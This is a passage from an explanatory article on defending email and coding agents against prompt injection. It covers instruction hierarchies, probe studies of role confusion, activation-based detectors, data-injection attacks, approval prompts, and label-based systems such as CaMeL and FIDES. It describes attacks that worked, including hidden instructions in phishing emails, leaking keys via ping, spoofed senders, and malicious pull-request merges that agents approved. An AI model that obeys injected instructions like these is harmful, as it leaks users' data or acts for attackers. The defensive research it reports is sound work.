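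**Summaries with no actions.** An assistant that can't send, delete or book anything gives an attacker far fewer ways to do harm, but its user has to do that work by hand. The restriction must also cover what the assistant displays, since EchoLeak needed only an image in an answer. Even a plain-text summary can mislead its reader. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a real campaign that the security firm Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The emails carried a malicious attachment for the recipient and hidden text for the recipient's assistant, which could make the summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. In another of its examples, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details, which the employee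 would then carry out even though the assistant couldn't.

**Separate handling of first-time senders.** The assistant can summarise a newcomer's message in a session with no access to the rest of the mailbox, and show the summary apart from other mail. The company can then still hear from new customers, while a hostile message can expose little data. However, the assistant can't connect the message with earlier mail, so a customer who writes from a new address about an old order gets a poor answer. The software also needs a rule for when a sender stops being new. If one earlier message is enough, an attacker can write twice, so it is safer to wait until the user has replied or added the sender as a contact. An attacker can also get around this measure by using the stolen account of a known sender.

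A support desk may get most of its messages from first-time senders, so it would have to use the separate session by default. An executive's assistant deals mostly with known senders, so stolen accounts are the greater worry, and a payment request should need approval outside the mailbox, whoever appears to have sent it.

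## Telling imported content from out-of-band information

Imported content is material an agent works on, such as an email or a web page, that someone other than the user or developer may have written. Out-of-band information arrives through a channel that the writers of imported content can't write to, like the telephone companies' separate channel for control tones. An agent needs imported content as evidence and out-of-band information to establish what it is authorised to do.

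### A test for each item

Two questions sort most items:

1. Could someone who writes imported content have written this too?
2. Can software confirm where it came from without asking the model?

An item is out-of-band only if the answer to the first question is no and the answer to the second is yes. Asking the model doesn't count, because its answer depends on everything in the context window, including any text an attacker has put there. If a program asks the model whether the user approved a payment, an email claiming that the user did may change the answer.

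| Item | Could an outside writer have written it? | Can software confirm its origin? | Treat it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request the user types | No, if the application accepts only the user's own typing | Yes, from the login and the keyboard input | Out-of-band |
| Text the user pastes | Yes | Only that the user pasted it | Imported |
| A sender address that the mail server has verified | Not without control of the sender's account or mail system | Usually | Out-of-band, but only as evidence of which account sent the message |
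| A name or address in the text of a message | Yes | No | Imported |
| A click on an approval button | No, if the application checks that the click is genuine | Yes | Out-of-band, for the exact action on display |
| A developer's policy stored in the application | No | Yes | Out-of-band |

Pasted text is the easiest to misjudge, because it arrives in the user's own message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user pastes a productivity article and asks for a summary. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, point out the strange line and ask whether the user meant it. An application can help by recording which part of the message the user pasted and passing it to the model separately.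 The user's own notes will sometimes be treated as a stranger's text when pasted, but the user can still type a request about them.

A verified sender address identifies the account that sent a message, but someone else may have written the text, as when a colleague forwards a stranger's email. An assistant could reasonably use the address to sort mail, but not to authorise a payment.

Developer policy counts as out-of-band information only if the developer wrote it and the application stores it where outsiders can't change it. That excludes rules files in copied repositories and plug-ins' descriptions of their tools.

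### Why the context window removes the protection

Suppose a purchasing system records that the finance director has approved an invoice. If the payment program looks up that record itself, the supplier's email cannot change the result. But if the application copies the approval into the prompt as text, the model receives it in the same sequence as the email, which may contain a similar line. The email still cannot alter the record, but the payment now depends on whether the model correctly distinguishes the two lines.

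Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models tell imported content from out-of-band information. Applications mark each part of the context window with a role, such as system, user or tool. The researchers put identical passages of web text inside the markers for five roles, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the role from a model's internal activations. Because only the markers differed, the probes could learn only the markers' effect.

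They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool output. If the markers determined how a model represents text, the probes should have classified the messages as tool output. Across four open models, the probes instead gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. Writing style, which an attacker controls, outweighed the markers set by the application.

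The probes' readings also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the command stayed the same while the surrounding text varied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe's reading of the command was least user-like, and 70% of the time in the group where it was most user-like. In a separate test on chat models, the researchers rewrote hostile text to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

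The further a passage was from the start of the prompt, the less strongly the probes identified it as system text, and adding more system markers made no difference. A model may therefore give less weight to genuine instructions near the end of a long policy, even when nobody is attacking. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

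### Levels of authority

AI companies rank the roles to try to make the markers affect which instructions a model follows. Researchers at OpenAI proposed such a ranking, called an instruction hierarchy, in 2024. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) repeats a comparison from that period between a model without a hierarchy and a computer that runs everything "in kernel mode", with the operating system's full privileges.

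The October 2025 version of the Model Spec has six levels:

1. *Root*: OpenAI's rules that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. *System*: OpenAI's system-level rules, and system messages.
3. *Developer*: instructions from the developer of the application.
4. *User*: instructions from the user.
5. *Guideline*: defaults that a user or developer can override without saying so explicitly.
6. *No authority*: tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text, attachments, images and other media in any message.

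Under this rule, material in the last group has "no authority by default", so the model must treat any instructions in it as information. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to this rule.

The last level does something that ranking alone can't do. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the hierarchy as a procedure. It starts with the set B₀ of all possible responses and goes through the roles from the highest to the lowest:

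Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. Some responses satisfy both requests, so the intersection isn't empty and the email's instruction stands. The ranking only settles conflicts, and this instruction conflicts with no other written instruction. If emails have no authority, the email contributes no set Cᵢ, which solves the problem in theory.

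*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes between which instruction a model follows when instructions conflict and whether it separates instructions from data. Separating instructions from data matters more when choosing a model for an email agent, and a high score on a hierarchy benchmark may not show that a model can do so.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Spec as partly a target that the company's production models don't yet fully reflect. One reason is that training can't cover every situation. Another is that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

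### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

People often want an agent to follow instructions that someone else wrote. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to set up a project as its README describes, or an employee might ask an assistant to apply the new procedures on the company wiki. An agent that treated these documents only as information couldn't do either task.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* let untrusted content have authority only if a higher-level instruction "explicitly" delegated it. The October version dropped that word. OpenAI says relevant tool outputs may now have implicit authority if this fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. This makes sense for coding, where a user who asks for a new feature expects the agent to follow the project's style rules without being told, but it leaves more of the decision to the model.

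OpenAI wants the model to ignore instructions that clearly have nothing to do with the task, and to follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state its assumption prominently. In one example, an attacker has altered a security page on the company wiki, and the user asks the assistant to follow it. The page includes steps to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights, and the model should question these before doing anything.

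Those steps are blatant, however. A competent attacker would add something that looked like routine administration, as in the restructuring email that fooled ChatGPT. OpenAI also suggests that an instruction file in the current directory is probably more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder. That is true of a project the user's own team maintains, but not of a repository the user just copied from a stranger. The file has the same name and location in both cases, so the repository's origin, which software can check, is better evidence.

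The user's request to follow the document is out-of-band, while the steps in the document are imported. The user has approved a kind of task without seeing each step, so it helps to set limits before the agent opens the document. The Model Spec proposes recording an agent's scope in structured fields, such as the tools it may use, a deadline and a spending limit. For a checklist on setting up a new employee, the scope could allow the agent to create one account in each of two named systems by six o'clock, spend nothing and leave existing permissions alone. If someone has added a step that gives an outsider administrator rights, software can refuse it, however reasonable it sounds.

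Such limits have drawbacks. A user who hasn't read the checklist may not know what it requires, and will have to approve extra steps if the scope is too narrow. The proposed record also has a free-text field, which ordinary software can't enforce.

A developer can also delegate authority over only part of a task. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop lets customers' stored preferences affect the style of its assistant's replies but not their substance. One customer's preferences ask for a closing phrase and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should use the phrase but refuse the discount.

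### Marking the data

OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted data in dedicated blocks, or otherwise in a structured format such as JSON, which gives each piece of data a named field. This takes little effort and helps the model find where a document begins and ends. It is probably most useful against accidents, such as a manual whose instructions were meant for a human reader. It is weaker against an attacker, because the model can still misjudge the text inside the block.

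Some developers also repeat their own instruction after the untrusted text, as a reminder. Guo and colleagues found that this made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. On a version of the model with extra hierarchy training, reminders and similar measures added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some made both worse. Wording that helped one model may be useless or harmful with its successor, so a team should retest it after each model change.

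### Training models to respect the ranking

Prompt wording guarantees nothing, so providers train models to prefer instructions from higher-ranking roles. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training data has a similar effect. In recorded conversations, the model nearly always follows the system prompt, so a model trained on them will tend to do the same.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in four steps.

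1. A higher-ranking message sets a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN. A short program can check whether a response breaks it.
2. A second model writes a lower-ranking message intended to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tries it out and revises it.
3. GPT-5-Mini produces several responses to the final message, and the program grades them.
4. Training makes the responses that kept the rule more likely.

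The training set also included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the developer has said isn't confidential. Refusing these counted as a failure. When the researchers left these requests out, the model's average score on tests of unnecessary refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

Training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The model resisted 100% of attacks in OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections, up from 44%, but improved only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark. Its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

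The internal injection set was fixed in advance. For a harder test, OpenAI offered 127 people bounties for breaking the rules in the training tasks and let them revise their attacks. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. With a second copy of the model checking the responses, the rate was 7.1%. These tasks mostly required the model to follow simple rules, so the rates don't apply directly to email agents. The attackers also made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model and could see how it responded, which the sender of a hostile email usually can't.

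Ye and colleagues argue that training mostly teaches models to recognise familiar attacks rather than to track who wrote what. That would explain why a model can score perfectly on a fixed test and still fail when attackers adapt their methods. If so, a model that has learned to associate file uploads with attacks may also hesitate when its own user asks for one.

### Detectors

A detector is a classifier that checks content for injected instructions before the agent acts on it. Most detectors take the text as input, but some use the internal activations of a model processing it.

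In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of the second type on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with an attack than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5. The best detector for each model scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions absent from its training.

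The models often followed the injected instructions even though their activations contained a clear sign of the attack. When the researchers used the detector to decide when to insert a short piece of cautionary reasoning, the attack success rate on difficult tasks fell from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B.

This is compatible with the finding that models mistake injected text for a user's, because the two sets of probes measure different things. A model's activations could reflect both that a text resembles a user's request and that something about the tool output is unusual.

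A high AUROC doesn't mean that a detector can safely block mail. About a quarter of the test cases contained an attack, far more than in a normal inbox. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless emails will raise about 500 false alarms for each attack it catches. Restricting what the agent can do with a flagged email would be more practical than deleting it.

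Reading activations also requires access to a model's internals. A company using a commercial model may be able to get around this by running a small open model next to it, purely as a detector. A detector built on Qwen3-8B worked about as well on records of other models' sessions as those models' own detectors did.

### Confusion inside a single record

Separating instructions from data is not enough, because a single piece of data can contain both trusted and untrusted parts. In a record returned by an email tool, for example, the mail service fills in the sender, while whoever wrote the message controls the subject and body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim et al., July 2026) showed that models can mistake part of the body for one of the trusted fields.

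To describe the difference from ordinary injection, they let I be the instructions, D_T the trusted data, D_U the untrusted data and x the attacker's text, which always arrives inside D_U.

- *Injected instructions*: the model behaves as if x belonged to I.
- *Injected data*: the model behaves as if x belonged to D_T.

When an attacker injects data, the agent keeps working on the user's task but gets a fact wrong, such as who sent a message. A user might ask the agent to reply to a colleague's latest email, and it replies to a stranger's instead. The attacker only needs to write content that the agent will read and know roughly how the agent formats its data. The model gets the sender wrong even though the software that handles the record still has the correct one.

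The benchmark's 157 test cases cover emails, calendar events, shared files, GitHub issues and comments, paper reviews and web pages. The questions are simple, such as who wrote the first comment. The table shows the range across six models released or previewed in late 2025.

| Defence | Attack success, JSON data | Correct answers without an attack, JSON data | Attack success, web page data | Correct answers without an attack, web page data |
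|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Unpredictable field names | 0–3% | 74.1–83.9% | 0% | 97.8–100% |
| Stripping characters from untrusted fields | 0–3% | 67.9–72.3% | 0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

On web page data, the attack always worked against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and worked a third of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Unpredictable names were a better defence than stripping characters. The application adds random characters to the names of fields or page elements, so an attacker who writes the content in advance can't know them. OpenAI's Atlas browser already does something similar for page elements. The names have to stay secret, because attacks on web page data again succeeded 60% to 100% of the time when the attacker had the right name. The method can't protect running text, because it needs data with named fields. Stripping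 characters did more damage to ordinary work, since web addresses and file paths need many of the characters it removes.

In tests of complete GPT-5.2 agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, ordinary injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, whichever defence the agent had. Injected data succeeded in 49.1% of attempts with no added defence and in up to 50% with one. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector that reads incoming text, flagged 35% of the injected instructions but none of the 108 data attacks, which contain no suspicious commands. Only strict label tracking, which software performs outside the model, stopped all the data attacks.

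The attacks worked on real products too. An attacker could post content on a web page that made Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser click on something the attacker chose. An attacker could also pose as a project's maintainer in a GitHub comment and get Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run commands. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

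A program that needs to know who sent an email should use the message's identifier to look up the sender in the mail system, rather than rely on the model's account of the message. The program must also be careful about where it gets the identifier, because a model that has confused two messages may supply the wrong one.

### What an approval prompt should show

A genuine click on an approval button shows that the user agreed to something, but if the model wrote the description of the action, imported content may have affected what the user thought they were approving.

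Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with pull requests. An outsider submitted malicious code to a project, along with text that made the agent misread the record of its own review. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all asked the user before merging the code, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the same misreading, which made the merge look safe. The user's out-of-band approval was therefore based on content from the attacker.

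Automated reviewers can mislead people in the same way. In the AgentDojo tests, a second model checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks and referred 14 to a human. For 13 of those 14, it gave a reason unrelated to the attack, which would have sent the human looking in the wrong place.

Ordinary software should generate the approval prompt, which should show the exact action the software will take. For an email, the prompt should show every recipient's full address, the complete text and the attachments. For a code merge, it should show the changes GitHub will merge and the account that submitted them, both fetched directly from GitHub. The model's explanation may still be useful, but it should appear separately, labelled as AI-written. The software should store the approval with these exact details and ask again if any of them change.

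Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could catch the malicious merge by checking the pull request outside the agent, but that doing so defeats the purpose of an automated review. The objection is weaker for an email, where a glance at the recipient may be enough. For a change of two thousand lines, an accurate display contains everything the user needs to spot the problem, but the user doesn't have time to read it all.

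OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything. To reduce this risk, an inbox assistant could save drafts without asking and ask only before it sends something outside the company.

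## Enforcing the separation in software outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce a separation that a language model can't, because its checks use only the source of each piece of data and what the agent is about to do with it, so it doesn't have to interpret the text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an unfamiliar program. The model may request any action, but separate code allows or blocks it.

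This works only if every action goes through the check, which security engineers call complete mediation. Claude Code, for example, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not before `ping`, a command for testing connections. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent read secret keys and leak them through `ping`.

### Labels and the check before an action

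A label is a mark that software attaches to data. An integrity label records how far the data's origin is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out how an agent program can use both. In simplified notation, each piece of data has a label (i, R), where i is either *trusted* or *untrusted* and R is the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

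(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where i is trusted only if i₁ and i₂ both are. A result is therefore as untrusted as its least trusted input and as secret as its most secret one. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

The integrity half is the inheritance rule from the inventory, applied automatically. A model's output gets the combined label of everything the model received.

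Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic ones:

- *Integrity*: an action with consequences may go ahead only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- *Confidentiality*: data may go out only if everyone who would receive it is in R.

Suppose Ann asks an assistant to summarise a proposal from a stranger. The proposal contains an email address and text that makes the model try to send Ann's budget to that address. Only Ann and Ben may read the budget.

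| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context window afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ann asks for a summary | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| The agent opens the proposal | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, anyone may read |
| The agent extracts the address | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, anyone may read |
| The agent opens the budget | Trusted, only Ann and Ben may read | Untrusted, only Ann and Ben may read |
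| The agent requests an email to the address with the budget attached | Untrusted, only Ann and Ben may read | The software blocks the call |

The call fails both policies because the model chose it after reading untrusted text and the stranger isn't allowed to read the budget. Rewording the proposal wouldn't help the stranger, because the software doesn't check the wording.

Either policy alone would have stopped this email. But the confidentiality policy wouldn't stop an injected instruction to delete a file, since deletion leaks nothing, and the integrity policy wouldn't stop the agent from mistakenly sending the budget to the wrong person when all its inputs were trusted.

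The software would also block the email if Ann had asked the agent to send the budget to the address in the proposal. It can't tell the two cases apart, but it can show Ann the address and the file and ask her whether to send the email. Her answer is out-of-band information, so it can authorise the email even though the proposal couldn't.

Labels can also prevent accidental leaks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an assistant to answer some email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the assistant has read both emails, its reply is labelled {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the assistant can't send it to Marco without asking Alex.

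### Fixing the plan before reading

A simpler approach is for the agent to choose all its actions before it reads anything untrusted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this design and five others. All six limit what an agent can do, on the principle that once the agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

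| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any results | Change the content that the calls carry |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get a document misclassified |
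| Dual LLM | The model that acts never reads untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Supply false values |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Supply false values |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the query made from the request |

If a user asks a plan-then-execute agent to email today's schedule to a manager, the agent commits to two tool calls, reading the calendar and then emailing the manager's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The design guarantees which tools the agent calls, provided the user's request contains no hostile text.

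*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack in AgentDojo. In 97 of them, the attack requires a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan in advance generally defeats it without any labels. In the other 47, the plan already includes the calls the attacker needs.

A fixed plan can also be too flexible to protect anything. One of the banking tasks is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' tests, a model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for, and an attack succeeded. More often the plan is too rigid, because an agent can't plan how to deal with a to-do list it hasn't read.

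### Splitting the work between two models

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. It works as follows:

1. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and decides which tools to call.
2. When somebody has to read outside text, the privileged model passes the job to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools.
3. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name.
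4. If the privileged model uses VAR1 in a tool call, the software fills in the stored answer.

An injection that takes over the quarantined model completely still can't call a tool, but the attacker controls what that model puts into VAR1. Suppose Ann asks the assistant to send the budget to Ben at the address in the meeting notes, and an outside guest has replaced Ben's address with their own. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the software fills in the guest's address and sends them the budget.

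### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) to close this gap by adding labels to the two-model split. An interpreter (software that runs a program step by step) sits between the models and the tools (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

1. The privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, working only from the user's request.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
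3. The quarantined model turns outside text into values, such as an email address. The interpreter stores each value with tags, called capabilities, that serve as its labels.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tags.

In the example of the altered notes, the program is still correct, but the address is tagged as coming from a document a guest could edit. A policy for the email tool can therefore hold the message until Ann confirms it.

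The protection depends on correct policies and an interpreter that tracks every label correctly. Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's interpreter fails to do this. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the value count as trusted. Also, if a program skips an instruction because of a secret value, the variable that the instruction would have changed keeps its public label, although its value now reveals something about the secret. To exploit this, an attacker would need a program with a particular structure, which is probably hard to arrange when the model writes the program before reading the attacker's text.

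Even a perfect interpreter can't check whether permitted data is true. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and someone has replaced the bill, the agent follows the user's request and pays the attacker. A policy could block every payment based on a file, but then the agent couldn't pay genuine bills. Garby and colleagues call this the "semantic limit" of such defences, because telling a false bill from a genuine one depends on the document's meaning rather than its origin.

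#### Results

Several groups have tested CaMeL while developing their own systems. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) used 15 open models, mostly small ones. Garby and colleagues ran only the banking tasks, with GPT-5.2, and compared CaMeL with its policies on and off. The table gives the share of AgentDojo's attack scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

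| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | None | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Wen and colleagues | CaMeL | 0% | 30.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | None | 16.7% | 59.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL without policies | 1 of 240 completed runs | 66.7% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL with policies | 0 of 231 completed runs | 37.5% |

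CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in all three tests, but it also kept the agent from completing a large share of its work. Small models often can't write a program that runs, which caused 68% of sessions to fail in Xu and colleagues' worst case. GPT-5.2 completed two thirds of the tasks with the policies off, so its failures come mainly from the policies, which forbid many tasks outright.

On the banking tasks, the policies stopped very few attacks that the two-model split hadn't already stopped. But AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed set, and recent models resist many of them without a defence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model on a selection of existing benchmark cases, and none of the attacks worked, even with no defence. On newly generated cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded with no defence. With CaMeL, 2.5% succeeded, but the agent completed only 27.5% of tasks.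 With a detection tool, 7.5% succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks. Many companies would prefer the detector for low-risk work, though it doesn't guarantee protection against future attacks.

CaMeL also costs more to run because it uses more tokens. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended GPT-4o agent on the median AgentDojo task. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers also have to document the exact format of each tool's output, because the model writes its program before seeing any output. They only have to do this once for each set of tools.

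### FIDES

In FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the main model, called the planner, works step by step like an ordinary agent and doesn't need a complete program in advance. Software keeps track of the context window's label. If a tool returns data that would make this label worse, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still read trusted fields directly, such as a date set by the mail system.

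Sometimes the next step depends on what a variable contains. The planner can then query a quarantined model, which can return only a restricted answer. For example, a user might want the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request.

1. The planner fetches the emails, which go into a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether they include a meeting request. Software forces the answer to be yes or no.
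3. The planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a second variable.
4. The planner creates the event from the second variable.

FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can let a yes-or-no answer influence an action and still refuse free text. A hostile email can cause a false yes, but that one-bit answer is too small to carry an instruction. The attacker may also control the event's details, unless the policy requires those details to be trusted.

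With the right labels and policies, FIDES guarantees that data can't flow directly anywhere the policies forbid. Someone who can observe the sequence of tool calls could still infer something from it, and the guarantee doesn't cover indirect signals such as timing. Costa and colleagues accept these limits because blocking every indirect flow would rule out too many ordinary tasks. False content can also get through. For example, an email could make the quarantined model write an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person.

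Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES, excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. Hiding data in variables therefore did not stop every attack by itself, and its main benefit was a higher task completion rate under the same policy checks.

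| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel because the policies allowed most of the travel tools anyway and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. FIDES's travel score rose to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

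Costa and colleagues got their perfect security result after marking each field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company doesn't know which fields attackers will use, so it has to label them from an inventory of who can write to each one.

#### Use in products

Microsoft has included FIDES as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts GitHub issues. A hostile issue may cause the agent to open a file of secrets, which FIDES allows. FIDES then treats the context window as private, so it blocks the agent from posting a public comment or requires a person's approval first.

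By default, the framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label one leaves a gap in the boundary without any warning. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would break more agents at first.

GitHub's MCP server can now label its results, and GitHub's command-line Copilot has experimental support for checking the labels. The server labels content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted, so trust depends on where the text is stored, not who wrote it. A private repository can contain a supplier's documentation or a customer's bug report, and an instruction in either would be labelled trusted.

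### When labels spread too far

The main objection to labels is that they spread until the agent can do very little. Under the inheritance rule, almost everything becomes untrusted after the agent reads one stranger's email, and confidentiality labels spread the same way after it reads one private file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion". In Costa and colleagues' test, policy checks reduced the ordinary agent's completion rate on the Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%.

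Policies also take a lot of work to write. To add an MCP server to Microsoft's experimental labelling software, a developer has to specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its outputs, and choose or write a policy. A company with 100 tools would have to do this for each one, and revise the work when suppliers change their tools.

Having the agent's own model write the policy saves work but weakens the protection. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence in which the model writes rules for each task and updates them as it goes. Attacks got past the rules on 14 of the 15 models. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest, because the larger models followed injected instructions more often and the rules they wrote didn't offset this.

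CapLite, Xu and colleagues' system, uses fixed code to derive its rules from the tools' names and descriptions. Before the model reads any tool results, it commits to every action that changes something. The code then allows an action only if the recipient, amount or other important value appears in the user's request, or the user confirms it. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1% of tasks, compared with 59.4% with no defence, mostly because small models planned badly. It also doesn't restrict the text of a message, so an attacker can still influence what the agent writes to the right person.

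Labelling each field separately lets an agent use a verified sender address without trusting the message body, and it keeps attackers from passing off part of the body as the sender. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tracks which individual records an agent has read, so the software can check a message against those records rather than the whole database. Finer labels help most before data reaches a model, because once several fields are in the same context window, the software has to combine their labels again. Researchers have proposed measuring how much each input affected the output, but these measurements are estimates, and an attacker might learn to manipulate them.

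Garby and colleagues built a banking agent, Randori, whose model may mark specific untrusted data as acceptable for a specific purpose, but only before reading the data. An agent that made such exceptions too freely would lose the benefit of labels. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Two of 1,296 attack runs across three models succeeded, both by replacing a payment file that the user had told the agent to follow. Without exceptions, the software blocked that attack, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

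*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Prudentia, which plans its steps to comply with the policies so that the software has less to block. It completed more tasks than earlier label-based systems that enforced the same policies, and relied less on human approval. Planning this way avoids unnecessary restrictions, but it can't help when every way of doing a task would violate the policies.

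**Fresh sessions.** A new context window contains no untrusted text, so its label starts clean. Garby and colleagues' programming language lets an agent open a temporary copy of a conversation, read a document there and then discard the copy. Anything returned from the copy keeps its label, so a summary can't bring untrusted text into the clean session unmarked. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets such a session keep its tools, but labels restrict those tools once the session has read something untrusted. Microsoft is considering whether labels could fade when an agent shortens its history. That would be risky, because the original text can still influence the shortened version.

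#### Hierarchical memory

AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, applies the idea of fresh sessions to every tool call. An attacker's text normally stays in the context window, where it can influence the agent again at each step. Wen and colleagues tested undefended agents on tasks with four tool calls. Attacks that arrived at the first call succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% at the second and 5.9% at the third.

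1. Before calling a tool, the main agent states which fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address.
2. A temporary worker agent receives the tool's output and extracts those fields. It doesn't receive the user's request or the main conversation.
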